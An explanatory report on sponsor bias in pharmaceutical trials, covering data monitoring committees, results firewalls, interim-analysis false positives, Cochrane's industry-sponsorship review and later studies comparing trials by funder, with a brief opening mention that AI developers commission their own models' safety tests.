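# Sponsor bias in clinical trials that independent monitoring cannot block, and its counterparts in AI safety testing

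## What a monitoring committee sees, and what it can block

Companies that make medicines also initiate and pay for many of the clinical trials that test them. This is a conflict of interest, and trials funded by manufacturers favour the manufacturer's product more often than other trials do. One safeguard is the monitoring committee, an independent group that looks at the results while a trial is running and keeps them from the company. It works well against one kind of interference. How much other interference it leaves untouched matters in medicine and also in artificial intelligence, where the companies that build AI models usually run or commission the models' safety tests, and where a similar committee might look attractive.

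### The trial and the people around it

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the product under test and which get the comparator, which may be a placebo, another drug, or a given dose of a drug. Each group is called an arm. The arms should therefore differ at the start only by chance, and a later difference too large to be chance is evidence that the treatment caused it. Many trials are also blinded, meaning that patients, doctors and outcome assessors do not know who is in which arm, so their hopes and suspicions about the treatment cannot affect what they report. A trial's endpoint is the outcome that decides whether it has succeeded.

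The sponsor is the company or public body that initiates the trial, takes responsibility for it and usually pays for it. It may delegate much of the work to a contract research firm or to a steering committee of investigators and outside experts, which normally includes the sponsor's own representatives.

Someone has to watch a trial's results as they come in. *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (Ellenberg, 2012) gives the extreme example of a trial that ends with 200 deaths in one arm and five in the other. Such a trial would draw severe criticism, because the difference must have been visible far earlier and many of those patients need not have died. In the early randomised trials, the investigators, the funder or a steering committee appointed by the funder monitored the results, often with the accumulating data widely known and no accepted rule for when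 to stop. In 1967 an outside advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health proposed formal monitoring committees instead, because people close to a trial could not be fully objective about interim results (comparisons between the arms while the trial is still running). These committees became common in drug companies' trials only from the 1990s.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a data monitoring committee as a group with relevant expertise that regularly reviews a trial's accumulating data and recommends to the sponsor whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. The definition comes from its draft guidance for sponsors, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). Most committee members are clinicians, and at least one should be a statistician.

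### Who decides, and who has seen the results

In this example, a company is testing a new drug for heart failure. The trial has nine steps, and at each one somebody makes a decision with or without knowing how the drug is performing.

| Step | Who decides | Who has seen results by arm |
|---|---|---|
| Question: which drug, for which patients | Sponsor | Nobody; there are none |
| Comparator | Sponsor, or its steering committee | Nobody |
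| Endpoint | Sponsor, or its steering committee | Nobody |
| Protocol, the trial's written plan | Sponsor and lead investigators; an ethics board reviews it | Nobody |
| Enrolment | Doctors at each site, under the sponsor's protocol | The monitoring committee and its statistician, once data accumulate |
| Interim looks | The committee recommends, the sponsor decides | The committee and its statistician |
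| Unblinding | Sponsor, when the trial is complete | From here on, the sponsor and investigators as well |
| Analysis | Sponsor's statisticians or contractors, normally under a plan fixed before unblinding | Sponsor and investigators |
| Publication | Sponsor and authors, often through the steering committee | Sponsor and authors |

The committee has privileged access to results only during the middle of a trial. The FDA's last final guidance on the subject, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), recommends that comparative reports go only to committee members until the trial is complete and the sponsor and investigators learn who received which treatment. Before that period there are no results to keep secret, and afterward the sponsor has all the data.

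At the early steps, before anyone has seen the trial's results, the company may already have a fair idea of which symptoms the drug relieves and which it doesn't. It may have run smaller trials of the same drug and read its competitors' publications. None of that knowledge comes from this trial, so no rule about the trial's interim data can restrict its use.

The ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, sees the plan before patients enrol. To protect them, it must find that the trial minimizes risks and that those risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the knowledge the trial should yield. Once the trial is running, the board generally sees only data pooled across all arms.

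### How the firewall works

A results firewall is a rule that people with a stake in the outcome do not see interim results, which go only to an independent body. In a drug trial, the monitoring committee's meetings therefore have an open and a closed session. Sponsor and investigators may attend the open session, which covers recruitment, dropouts and data quality, using only data pooled across the arms. In the closed session, the members meet alone with the statistician who prepared the comparison between the arms. The FDA treats such comparisons as unblinded data even when the arms are labelled only "A" and "B", so the rule still applies to them. If the trial needs a panel to decide whether a given event was a heart attack, that panel is not told which arm the patient was in. The monitoring committee should not take part in these decisions, because it knows the arms.

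The committee deliberately tells the sponsor little. When it wants no changes, its report can be a single sentence recommending that the trial continue as designed. When it does want a change, it should include only the data the sponsor needs to decide whether to make it.

Traditionally, the trial's main statistician also prepared the interim analyses, and so sat in on design discussions while knowing the results. The FDA worried in 2006 that even a statistician who stayed silent might give something away through facial expression or body language. According to Ellenberg, industry trials usually address this by having two statisticians. One works with the trial team, and the other sees the interim data and reports to the committee, but may know the trial less well.

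### Five looks at a useless drug

One reason for these precautions is the risk of false positives. By convention, a trial usually counts as positive if chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one less than 5% of the time. If the heart-failure drug does nothing, a single test at the end therefore has a 5% chance of producing a false positive.

Now let the sponsor test five times, after each fifth of the data has arrived, and stop the trial at the first success. Were the five tests unrelated to one another, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. They are related, because every look includes all the data from the looks before it. If *Z*ₖ is the standardised difference between the arms at look *k*, the correlation between an earlier look *j* and a later look *k* is √(*j*/*k*), and the quantity of interest is the probability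 that the size of *Z*ₖ exceeds 1.96 at one or more of the five looks. The running total comes out as follows:

| Looks so far | Chance of a false positive by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 10.7% |
| 4 | 12.6% |
| 5 | 14.2% |

So the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%, even though no one has altered any measurements. The usual test checks for both benefit and harm, and half of these false positives would make the drug look harmful. A company would get a falsely favorable result about 7% of the time instead of 2.5%.

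The false-positive rate rises with the number of interim looks at the data. The statistician Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that ten unadjusted looks raise it to nearly 20%, and that a stricter threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts the result. Ellenberg recalls that in the early decades investigators routinely looked at interim data and often ended a trial as soon as the difference reached nominal significance. During the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians worked out stopping rules that allow several looks while holding the overall false-positive rate at the chosen level.

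The stopping rule would hold the false-positive rate at 5% even if the company saw every interim result, as long as the company kept to the pre-set threshold. The firewall keeps those results from the company because outsiders could not be confident that it had done so, and because a stopping rule leaves room for judgement. A committee may let a trial continue after the results cross the boundary for benefit, for instance if a safety problem has appeared, and it will usually accept weaker evidence for stopping because of harm than for stopping because of success. It makes sense to leave those judgements to people who gain nothing either way.

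### Changes that the results would invite

A sponsor that knows the interim results could alter a trial as well as stop it. Trials last for years, and outside events can give honest reasons to change them midway. Ellenberg imagines a trial whose endpoint is improvement in heart failure. Another trial of the same or a related drug then reports a large gain in survival but little effect on heart failure, and the sponsor considers making survival its main endpoint. The change may be sensible, but if anyone in the discussion already knows that survival looks good in the sponsor's own trial, nobody can tell whether the sponsor would have made the change had survival looked bad.

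The FDA has the same concern about closing recruitment in one subgroup of patients, adding or changing the subgroups chosen for analysis, and changing the entry criteria or the size of the trial. Making these decisions with knowledge of the results would introduce what the agency calls "unavoidable, but unmeasurable bias". Doctors at the trial sites could also bias the trial, because those who know the early trend may recruit different patients or watch them differently.

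The firewall is a strong protection against a sponsor steering a trial midway, because it keeps the sponsor from seeing where the trial is heading. It also benefits the sponsor. A company that knows nothing about the interim comparison can respond to outside news, change an endpoint or enlarge the trial, and still defend the result. Companies also want interim results for ordinary business reasons, such as deciding whether to build a factory, but the FDA advises them to do without. The blinding is imperfect because pooled figures can hint at how the treatment groups compare, so the FDA would restrict even those figures to people who need them to manage the trial.

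Adaptive trials are designed to change in response to interim results. The protocol sets out beforehand which features may change, such as the number of patients or the share assigned to each arm, and on what evidence. The monitoring committee or a separate body can then apply the plan, but it should not devise new adaptations after seeing the results.

### What the committee may not do

The committee can see unblinded data, but it can only make recommendations. Under the 2024 draft, the sponsor establishes the committee, and the sponsor, the steering committee or both generally appoint its members. The sponsor makes the final decisions, including whether to stop the trial. The FDA also wants the committee's charter to note that members should have no role in redesigning the trial after reviewing unblinded data, because someone who knows the results cannot choose an endpoint without being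 influenced by them. The sponsor is kept away from the data for the same reason. If harms accumulate in one arm, however, the committee may recommend a lower dose, tighter entry criteria or dropping the arm.

As of late July 2026, the FDA still listed its 2024 guidance as a draft that was not in effect. The 2006 guidance therefore remains the latest final version, and the two agree on these points. Neither binds sponsors as a regulation would. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), which publishes recommendations on how to run trials, gives much the same advice. CTTI (2025) advises committees not to take any part in redesigning a trial once they have seen unmasked data, and leaves the final decision with the sponsor if the committee and sponsor cannot settle a disagreement.

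A committee has more freedom before the first patient enrols. The FDA sees many advantages in an early first meeting at which members discuss the protocol and the analysis plan and suggest modifications. No results exist yet to bias their advice, and an experienced member who spots a poor endpoint may well persuade the sponsor to change it. But this is a weak safeguard against a biased design. CTTI recommends that members read the protocol and the analysis plan, but it makes feedback on the protocol optional and limits it to issues that would help the committee carry out its own responsibilities. Those responsibilities are to weigh benefit against risk as data arrive and to protect the trial's integrity, and a committee can fully meet both even when the trial compares the new drug with a weak competitor.

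Critics of monitoring committees usually question their independence, and they have evidence. The FDA concedes that committees are rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor, which generally picks the members and pays them. Ellenberg recalls that the chair of the committee for one important trial of the painkiller Vioxx had nontrivial financial ties to its manufacturer, which later withdrew the drug over cardiovascular harm. Many trials have no committee, because FDA regulations require one only for certain emergency research without patients' consent.

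Suppose every trial had a committee of competent members with no ties to the sponsor, and the sponsor followed every recommendation within the committee's remit. The sponsor would still choose the question, the comparator and the endpoint, and would still analyse and publish the results. In this report, a channel is any decision through which a sponsor can tilt what a study appears to show. The firewall blocks a channel if the sponsor would need interim results to use it, and otherwise leaves it open, however good the committee is.

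The heart-failure company's endpoint shows how the test works, because the company could tamper with it at three points. It could switch to survival halfway through if survival looked good, but it would need interim results to know that, so the firewall stops it. It could instead choose at the outset the measure on which its earlier studies suggest the drug will do well, which requires no results from the trial. Or it could wait until unblinding and build the published article around whichever outcome came out best. For that it needs only the final results, which it is entitled to see by then.

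## How much more often manufacturer-funded studies favour the product

A sponsor that uses the channels the firewall leaves open should get favourable results more often than researchers with nothing to sell. Since the mid-1990s, people have tested this by collecting the published trials of a class of drugs, sorting them by who paid, and comparing the share in each group that favours the product. The gap between the two shares is called the sponsor effect, a term that covers any difference in results or conclusions between manufacturer-funded studies and others, whatever the cause.

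### What the Cochrane reviewers counted

Andreas Lundh and four colleagues pooled these counts in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), using papers that had each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Cochrane is an international organisation whose reviewers search for every study on a medical question and combine the findings.

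The team searched four databases up to 2015, checked the reference lists of the papers they found, wrote to authors for unpublished data and set no language limit. The update added 27 papers to an earlier edition, for a total of 75. The philosopher Sergio Sismondo, a co-author of that earlier edition, says in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021) that the 75 papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

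The reviewers counted favourable results (what the data showed) separately from favourable conclusions (how the trial's authors interpreted the data). The review's abstract does not define "favourable", but later studies of the same kind show how researchers may define it. *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain* (Rufato, Prado and colleagues, 2026) counted a result as positive if the trial's measure of pain showed a statistically significant difference. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) counted a conclusion as favourable if the abstract claimed that the product was better, or no worse in trials designed to show only that, even if the claim held only for a subgroup of patients.

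These are the pooled figures. A risk ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in industry studies. The 95% interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the data.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers | Cochrane's grading of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable harms results | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
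| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | None in the abstract |

The first row is the most reliable. The figure for conclusions is slightly larger, but the reviewers trusted the evidence for it less. On harms, the abstract calls industry and other studies "similar", but the comparison rests on four papers, and the interval runs from a third less often to almost three times as often. That is too little evidence to establish similarity or to tell whether industry trials make products look safer.

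As of August 2026, the 2017 edition was still the current one on Cochrane's site. Its pooled figures cover papers published by 2015, which report trials conducted earlier.

### What 1.27 means in practice

A risk ratio multiplies a starting rate. If 60 of every 100 trials without industry money favour the product, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 76 of every 100 industry trials do, with an interval of about 70 to 82. If the starting figure is 40, the industry figure is about 51. At any starting rate, the excess is 0.27 out of every 1.27, so about one in five of industry's favourable results would be missing if industry trials favoured the product only as often as the others.

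The ratio measures how often studies favour the product, not by how much, so it doesn't mean that industry trials make drugs look 27% more effective. Nineteen of the papers looked at the size of the effect, but the Cochrane team could not pool them because their reporting methods and results varied too much.

Industry studies were also less likely to draw conclusions that matched their results. If 90 of 100 independent studies did so, about 75 of 100 industry studies would. *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (2013), a set of slides by the statistician Jonathan Sterne, gives a well-known example of such a mismatch. A Merck-funded trial published in 2000 compared the company's painkiller Vioxx with an older one, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had fewer ulcer complications but five times the risk of a heart attack (interval 1.7 to 14.5). The trial paper described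 this as consistent with the theory that naproxen protects the heart. Two of its thirteen principal authors worked for Merck, and the other eleven had financial ties to the company. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, four years after the heart attack figures were published.

### Well-run trials and convenient questions

One would expect biased trials to be badly run, and reviewers have a standard way to check. Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool is a list of the ways in which a trial can go wrong, and for each one the reviewer rates the risk as low, high or unclear. The Cochrane team compared industry and other studies on five of them. One was blinding, and these were the other four:

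- **Sequence generation.** The order of assignment has to be truly random.
- **Allocation concealment.** The doctor who enrols a patient should be unable to foresee the next assignment, or sicker patients may drift into one arm.
- **Follow-up.** If many patients drop out, those who remain may no longer be comparable.
- **Selective outcome reporting.** The article should report the outcomes that the researchers planned to measure, including the disappointing ones.

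The reviewers found no difference on these four. Industry studies did better on blinding, where they had a low risk of bias 1.25 times as often as the others (1.05 to 1.50, from 13 papers). The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that standard risk-of-bias assessments cannot explain.

The finding for selective outcome reporting deserves less weight than the rest. Sterne points out that the tool worked poorly for this item, since many reviewers marked it "unclear" and reviewers often disagreed. Reviewers also cannot rate trials that companies never published. But the result is plausible for how the published trials were conducted. Drug companies employ experienced trial staff who follow detailed written procedures, and Sterne saw little evidence that industry money makes flawed methods or fraud more likely.

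A well-run trial can still be part of a biased body of evidence. Suppose the heart-failure company tests its new drug against half the usual dose of an older one. A computer assigns the patients, nobody knows who is taking which drug, hardly anyone drops out, and the article reports every planned outcome. The trial correctly finds that the new drug does better than half a dose of the old one, and it would earn good ratings on all five items, but a doctor choosing between the two drugs at their normal doses would learn very little from it.

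The ratings measure whether a trial answers its question correctly, but they do not cover the choice of question. The Cochrane researchers' list of ways sponsors can influence a study, as reported by Medical Xpress (2017), starts with the framing of the question, followed by design, conduct, analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions.

A sponsor with a convenient question can even welcome an excellent monitoring committee and a strict firewall, since both make the answer more credible.

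Sismondo goes further and argues that the pooled figures show that funding itself biases trials, because he sees no reason to think that other funders skew results in any consistent direction. But the figures don't establish this, since companies might test better drugs, and comparing results by funder cannot distinguish that from bias. He is more persuasive on how funding would influence results. In most company-sponsored trials, he writes, the company or its contractors design the study, analyse it and write it up, so a company that funds a trial usually controls it too.

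### The argument over marking trials down for their funding

If the standard items miss something, reviewers could add funding to the list. Lisa Bero, another author of the Cochrane review, argued for this in 2013. *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias* (2016), an overview of published comments on the tool, records her reasons. She argued that funding source fits the definition of bias as a systematic error, that there is empirical evidence for its effect, and that the existing items do not capture it. Overlap with other items is not a problem, in her view, because risks of bias need not be mutually exclusive. She also argued that the bias may be present even where industry has paid for every trial in a field. She said her opponents assume that reviewers can identify every mechanism of bias, measure it perfectly and build it into their calculations.

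Sterne argued the opposite case at a Cochrane symposium in the same year. He called conflict of interest in medical research "a huge problem" and said reviewers were handling it badly. But he thought the trouble came mainly from unreported outcomes, unpublished trials and the choice of comparator, so a mark against each industry trial would put the blame in the wrong place. His example was the flu drug Tamiflu. He thought the meta-analysis had almost certainly left out negative studies, which probably biased its pooled estimate, but he saw little sense in rating the published trials as biased just because others were missing.

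So he recommended instead that reviewers display conflicts of interest in every review. Where most of the evidence comes from one company, he wanted them to search trial protocols, registries and regulators' files especially hard for missing results. He also wanted them to scrutinise the comparators, and for this he recommended wider use of network meta-analysis, which ranks all the available treatments together, even those that no trial has compared directly. He considered funding vital context for reading a review, but not a reason in itself to dismiss the evidence.

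Sterne and Bero partly disagree about what a rating is for. Sterne wants it to show whether a particular number is a trustworthy answer to a particular question, while Bero wants it to warn readers about anything known to push results in one direction, even if the mechanism is unknown. The Cochrane figures support part of each argument, since industry trials are well run, as Sterne says, but still produce more favourable results in a way the tool doesn't detect, as Bero says.

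Sterne's approach is more useful when reviewers can find the mechanism behind the bias. A doctor who learns that a trial used half the normal dose knows what is wrong with it, but one who learns only that it was industry-funded has to guess how far to discount the result. However, his approach needs documents that reviewers often lack. Rufato and colleagues could read a registered protocol for only 70 of the 430 trials in their sample. Without such documents, a general warning about funding may be the best a reviewer can offer.

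### Where Cochrane stands now

In its September 2008 handbook, Cochrane allowed reviewers to include funding in the bias rating, but in the March 2011 edition it told them not to, according to *Reporting of conflicts of interest from drug trials in Cochrane reviews*. Lundh (2018), in *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT) in Cochrane Reviews*, reported that 28 of 100 Cochrane reviews had still included funding or conflicts of interest in their ratings.

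The current version of the tool has no domain for funding. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* lists its five domains as the randomisation process, deviations from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result.

The discussions that shaped this version also led Cochrane's bias specialists to decide in 2015 to develop TACIT, a separate tool for conflicts of interest alone. In *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, Lundh, Boutron and colleagues describe how a reviewer answers guidance questions and judges whether there is "notable concern" about the trial's funders, about its main academic researchers, and then about the trial as a whole. The reviewer also records whether the available information was good enough to support the judgement. Reviewers can then analyse trials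 with and without notable concern separately, or check whether the review's answer changes when they leave out the trials with notable concern.

This is a sensible compromise because it gives funding a formal place in the review, as Bero wanted, and leaves the rating of each trial's methods as Sterne wanted it. The hard part is deciding how much conflict amounts to "notable concern". A Cochrane presentation on the tool's design listed that threshold as a challenge, along with incomplete information and the burden of giving reviewers another form. Progress has been slow. The working group held its final consensus meeting only in May 2025, and Cochrane's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* page offers reviewers an unpublished version, with a manuscript planned for early 2026.

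TACIT is limited by what trials disclose. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) gives a 34-item checklist of what a trial's protocol should contain, including the sources of funding, the sponsor's role in design, conduct, analysis and reporting, and the reason for the choice of comparator. Following the checklist would make a half-dose comparator much easier to spot but would not prevent one, because the checklist is not meant to prescribe how researchers design their trials.

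### Three newer samples

Since the Cochrane search ended in 2015, researchers have looked at other sets of trials, with mixed results.

Siena and colleagues examined the 600 most cited clinical trials published from 2019 onwards, counting citations up to the end of 2022. Industry had at least partly funded 409 of them, and 364 of those (89%) had conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product. The share was 92% where industry was the only funder and 80% where it shared the funding. There is no baseline from trials without industry funding, because the researchers assessed only whether conclusions favoured an industry-sponsored product. Highly cited trials are also more likely to be of drugs that work, since those trials are more likely to change practice and attract attention. The 89% therefore cannot be compared with the Cochrane ratio. The difference between sole and shared industry funding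 is more informative, though the two groups of trials may differ in other ways.

The sample also supports the point about well-run trials. The full protocol was available for 92% of the trials funded solely by industry, compared with 72% of the rest, and statistical analysis plans were also available more often for the industry-funded trials. But raw data were already available for only one of the 303 trials funded solely by industry, compared with 15 of the other 297.

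A much smaller study, by contrast, found no significant correlation between company involvement and the size of the benefit. *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy* (Kakazu, Assis and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 trials of talking therapy for insomnia delivered through apps and websites. Each trial was scored from 0, for no company involvement, to 4, for a trial whose authors all belonged to the company that made the product. The correlation between this score and the size of the benefit was 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. Unlike in the Cochrane review, the trials with company involvement tended to have weaker methods.

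Fourteen of the 23 trials scored 0, and only three had any author from the company. With only 28 comparisons, a correlation had to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant. The analysis could easily have missed a modest sponsor effect, so the study is weak evidence against one.

The tooth-extraction study, by Rufato and colleagues, is larger, covering 430 randomised trials of drugs for pain after wisdom-tooth removal. They found no significant association between sponsorship and positive results (p = 0.241), and describe sponsored and unsponsored trials as comparably reliable. But that test compared four groups at once: sponsored, possibly sponsored, unsponsored, and 182 trials with no funding statement. The two groups that matter most look less alike, with positive results in 111 of 127 sponsored trials (87%) and 76 of 98 unsponsored ones (78%).

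That works out at a risk ratio of 1.13, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.28. The data are consistent with no sponsor effect, and just about consistent with one as large as Cochrane's. Because 78% of the unsponsored trials succeeded, the ratio would have been only 1.29 even if every sponsored trial had succeeded.

Even if the gap of ten percentage points is real, funding may not be the direct cause. The sponsored trials were bigger, with a median of 199 patients against 60, and a bigger trial is more likely to produce a statistically significant result when the drug works. They also compared the drug with a placebo more often, in 88% of cases against 58%, and a painkiller beats a placebo more easily than it beats another painkiller.

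## Whether the difference survives when the question is held fixed

The sponsored tooth-extraction trials used a placebo more often than the others, which made many of them an easier test for the drug. A fairer test would compare trials of the same drug against the same comparator, some funded by the manufacturer and some not. Several groups of researchers have tried this, and their results don't fully agree.

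### Three explanations and what each predicts

Companies may simply test better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites an average cost of $35 million for a late-stage trial, which gives a company a strong reason to test only drugs that have already done well. The company would then get favourable results more often than researchers who choose drugs for other reasons, even if nobody did anything wrong.

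Companies may ask favourable questions, such as whether their drug beats an older one given at half the usual dose. Or they may distort the answers by running or analysing a trial in a way that helps the product, or by publishing only the trials that went well.

Suppose the heart-failure company and a university each run many trials of the new drug against the same dose of the same older drug, and count the same outcome. If companies get better results only because they test better drugs or ask favourable questions, the two sets of results should agree apart from chance, because the drug and the question are the same. If companies distort the answers, the company's results should look better, so a gap between matched trials is evidence of distortion. Finding no gap is evidence against distortion, but companies may still be choosing questions that suit them.

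### The ratio of odds ratios

A meta-analysis combines trials of one question, so it is a ready-made group of similar trials. Researchers can split each meta-analysis by funding, compare the two parts, and average the comparison over many meta-analyses. Their usual measure is the ratio of odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of patients who have it divided by the number who don't, and an odds ratio is the odds in the drug arm divided by the odds in the comparator arm. These are invented figures for the heart-failure drug:

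| Trial | Patients who go into hospital, new drug | Patients who go into hospital, comparator | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-funded | 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 | (20/80) ÷ (30/70) = 0.583 |
| Independent | 22 of 100 | 30 of 100 | (22/78) ÷ (30/70) = 0.658 |

Dividing 0.583 by 0.658 gives a ratio of odds ratios of 0.89. A ratio below 1 means that the funded trials show a larger benefit. Even a ratio fairly close to 1 can matter. In this example, the drug keeps ten patients in every 100 out of hospital in the company's trial and eight in the university's, so the benefit looks a quarter larger in the company's trial.

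*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight studies of this kind, covering 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials. The overall ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, which is compatible with no difference.

The eight studies had not all sorted trials in the same way, however, and the team had planned in advance to analyze the two kinds of study separately. Studies that sorted trials by commercial funding alone gave a ratio of 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17), while those that sorted them by the risk that a commercial funder had influenced the trial gave 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97). Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference between the two groups (p = 0.02).

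One interpretation is that a funder's control over a trial matters more than its money. A company that gives a university a grant and leaves it to design, analyse and publish the trial has few ways to bias the result. But the comparison is between different studies, which may have covered different treatments, and the team preferred ratios that were not adjusted for other features of the trials. Nejstgaard and colleagues say their results differ from earlier findings and need confirmation. Until then, they advise caution about commercially funded trials, especially those where the funder could directly influence the work.

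### The COMFIT project

The confirmation may come from COMFIT (Commercial Funding in Trials), a project from the same research group. In *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues describe asking other researchers for data on trials and their funding, whether or not the data had been published. They obtained 17 datasets, with 6,841 trials before cleaning. Seven of the datasets came from researchers who had recorded funding but never published an analysis of its effect. Including these seven is an improvement because researchers who find no sponsor effect may not publish, and a review of published analyses would then exaggerate the effect.

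The team then removed overlapping data and any meta-analysis whose trials all had the same type of funding, since these allowed no comparison. This left 554 meta-analyses with 4,936 trials. Companies at least partly funded 37% of the trials, 28% had only non-commercial funding, and the remaining 35% did not report a funder. The team also plans to adjust its analyses for the trials' size and risk-of-bias ratings.

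A conference abstract by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, gives a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), meaning that estimated benefits were larger in commercially funded trials. The ratio comes only from the largest of the 17 datasets, which holds about a fifth of the trials, and the team stresses that this is not its main analysis. The team compared trials by funding alone, so the result also complicates the idea that only control matters. As of October 2026, the group does not appear to have published final results.

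### The same two drugs under different funders

Oostrom made a closer comparison, using psychiatric drugs. The drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and over the next decade and a half paid for trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. With only three trials in the second group, chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided about one time in eight. So Oostrom collected as many such pairs as possible.

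The trials came from two large meta-analyses, one of antipsychotics and one of antidepressants. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment* (Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018) is the antidepressant meta-analysis. The main analysis covers 509 published, randomised, double-blind trials. For antidepressants, the outcome was the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half at eight weeks or the nearest available time.

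Oostrom measured how far each drug beat the placebo or, where there was none, the least effective arm, then checked whether that margin was larger when the drug's own manufacturer was involved. In sponsored trials of paroxetine, for example, 47% of patients improved on the drug and 31% on placebo, a margin of 16 percentage points. Without sponsorship, the figures were 25% and 23%, a margin of two points, or 14 fewer than with sponsorship. This example is fragile because Oostrom's online appendix lists 29 sponsored paroxetine arms in this comparison and only one unsponsored arm. But the margin was larger with sponsorship in 31 of 42 such comparisons.

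Over the whole sample, a drug's margin was 0.17 standard deviations larger in trials its manufacturer sponsored (interval about 0.07 to 0.27). The average margin was 0.35. These standard deviations measure variation between trial arms, not between patients. Sponsorship also made a drug 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective arm in its trial (the average was 39%) and 10 points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage (the average was 24%).

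Companies' choice of better drugs cannot explain this difference, because the drugs are the same. With nothing held fixed, the gap in the appendix is larger, at 0.38 standard deviations, and Oostrom attributes it partly to companies choosing more effective drugs. That figure is also inflated because the unsponsored group includes placebo arms, which never count as sponsored.

Another result fits distortion well. The gap was 0.25 for pairs tested only with industry money, by companies with different interests, compared with 0.16 for pairs tested in both industry and independent trials. If each company's trials lean towards its own drug, comparing rivals' trials should produce the larger gap, because the two biases point in opposite directions.

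The headline estimate falls to 0.10 if the analysis gives larger trials more weight or leaves out trials from before 1991. For antipsychotics alone, it is 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero in that sample.

### Trial design or missing trials?

Oostrom then looked for differences in how companies ran their trials. Within a pair of drugs, the sponsored trials took place about four years earlier, which could matter if a drug wins approval partly by chance and then performs less well in later trials. Using only trials from after approval reduced the gap slightly, to 0.145.

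Adjusting for number of patients, trial length, dose, age, sex, severity of illness and dropout rate left the gap at 0.16. Comparing only trials with similar doses and similar patients gave 0.19. Oostrom also predicted how much each drug should gain from the recorded features of its sponsored trials, and these explained about 4% of the gap.

This is weaker evidence against design than it looks. The interval around the 4% runs from −38% to 45%, so recorded features could still explain almost half of the gap. The data also omit other features that sponsors might influence, such as patients' willingness to keep taking the drug, their other illnesses, and how closely doctors watched them.

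Unpublished trials appear to matter more. Oostrom had results from 77 of them, and adding these to the sample reduced the gap by 20%. Sponsored arms were 15 percentage points more likely to be published when their results were one standard deviation better. For the other arms, the difference was three points, with no clear relationship between results and publication.

Most unpublished trials remain unknown, though, so Oostrom estimated how many were missing. Of 163 suitable antidepressant trials that entered a public registry between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in the sample. That suggests about four trials were registered for every one in the sample. Counting each known unpublished trial four times cuts the gap by about half. Enlarging the whole sample fourfold by adding copies of the 77 trials cuts it by about 90%.

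The 20% reduction comes from trials whose results are known. The 90% figure requires counting each of those 77 trials 19 times, and it assumes that the missing trials resemble them and that a rate from after 2005 applies to earlier decades. Oostrom calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It is good evidence that missing trials are a large part of the explanation, but the claim that they are most of it depends on assumptions nobody can check.

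Registration offers a separate test of whether hidden trials create the gap. A registered trial is harder to hide because its existence and main outcomes are publicly recorded before it starts. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to require registration for publication. If hidden trials create the gap, it should have narrowed afterwards. It fell from 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 to about 0.07 in later ones. Among registered trials the estimated gap is zero, but only 12% of the sample was registered, and the evidence that the gap differs between registered and unregistered trials is borderline.

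In the same years, a 2007 US law required sponsors to report many trials' results, and attitudes to openness were also changing. Oostrom therefore treats the registration result as only suggestive, but it is consistent with the evidence from unpublished trials.

### How much comes from dropping weak drugs

Companies can also improve their record legitimately, by abandoning drugs that do badly. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) measured how much of the improvement this explains, using 12,621 p-values for main outcomes from 4,977 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry. A p-value below 0.05 meets the usual standard for a positive trial. Phase II trials test a drug on relatively few patients. Phase III trials are larger, and the FDA relies mainly on them when deciding whether to approve a drug.

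| Sponsor | Significant results in phase II | Significant results in phase III |
|---|---|---|
| Not industry | 34.7% | 34.8% |
| Industry | 45.7% | 70.6% |

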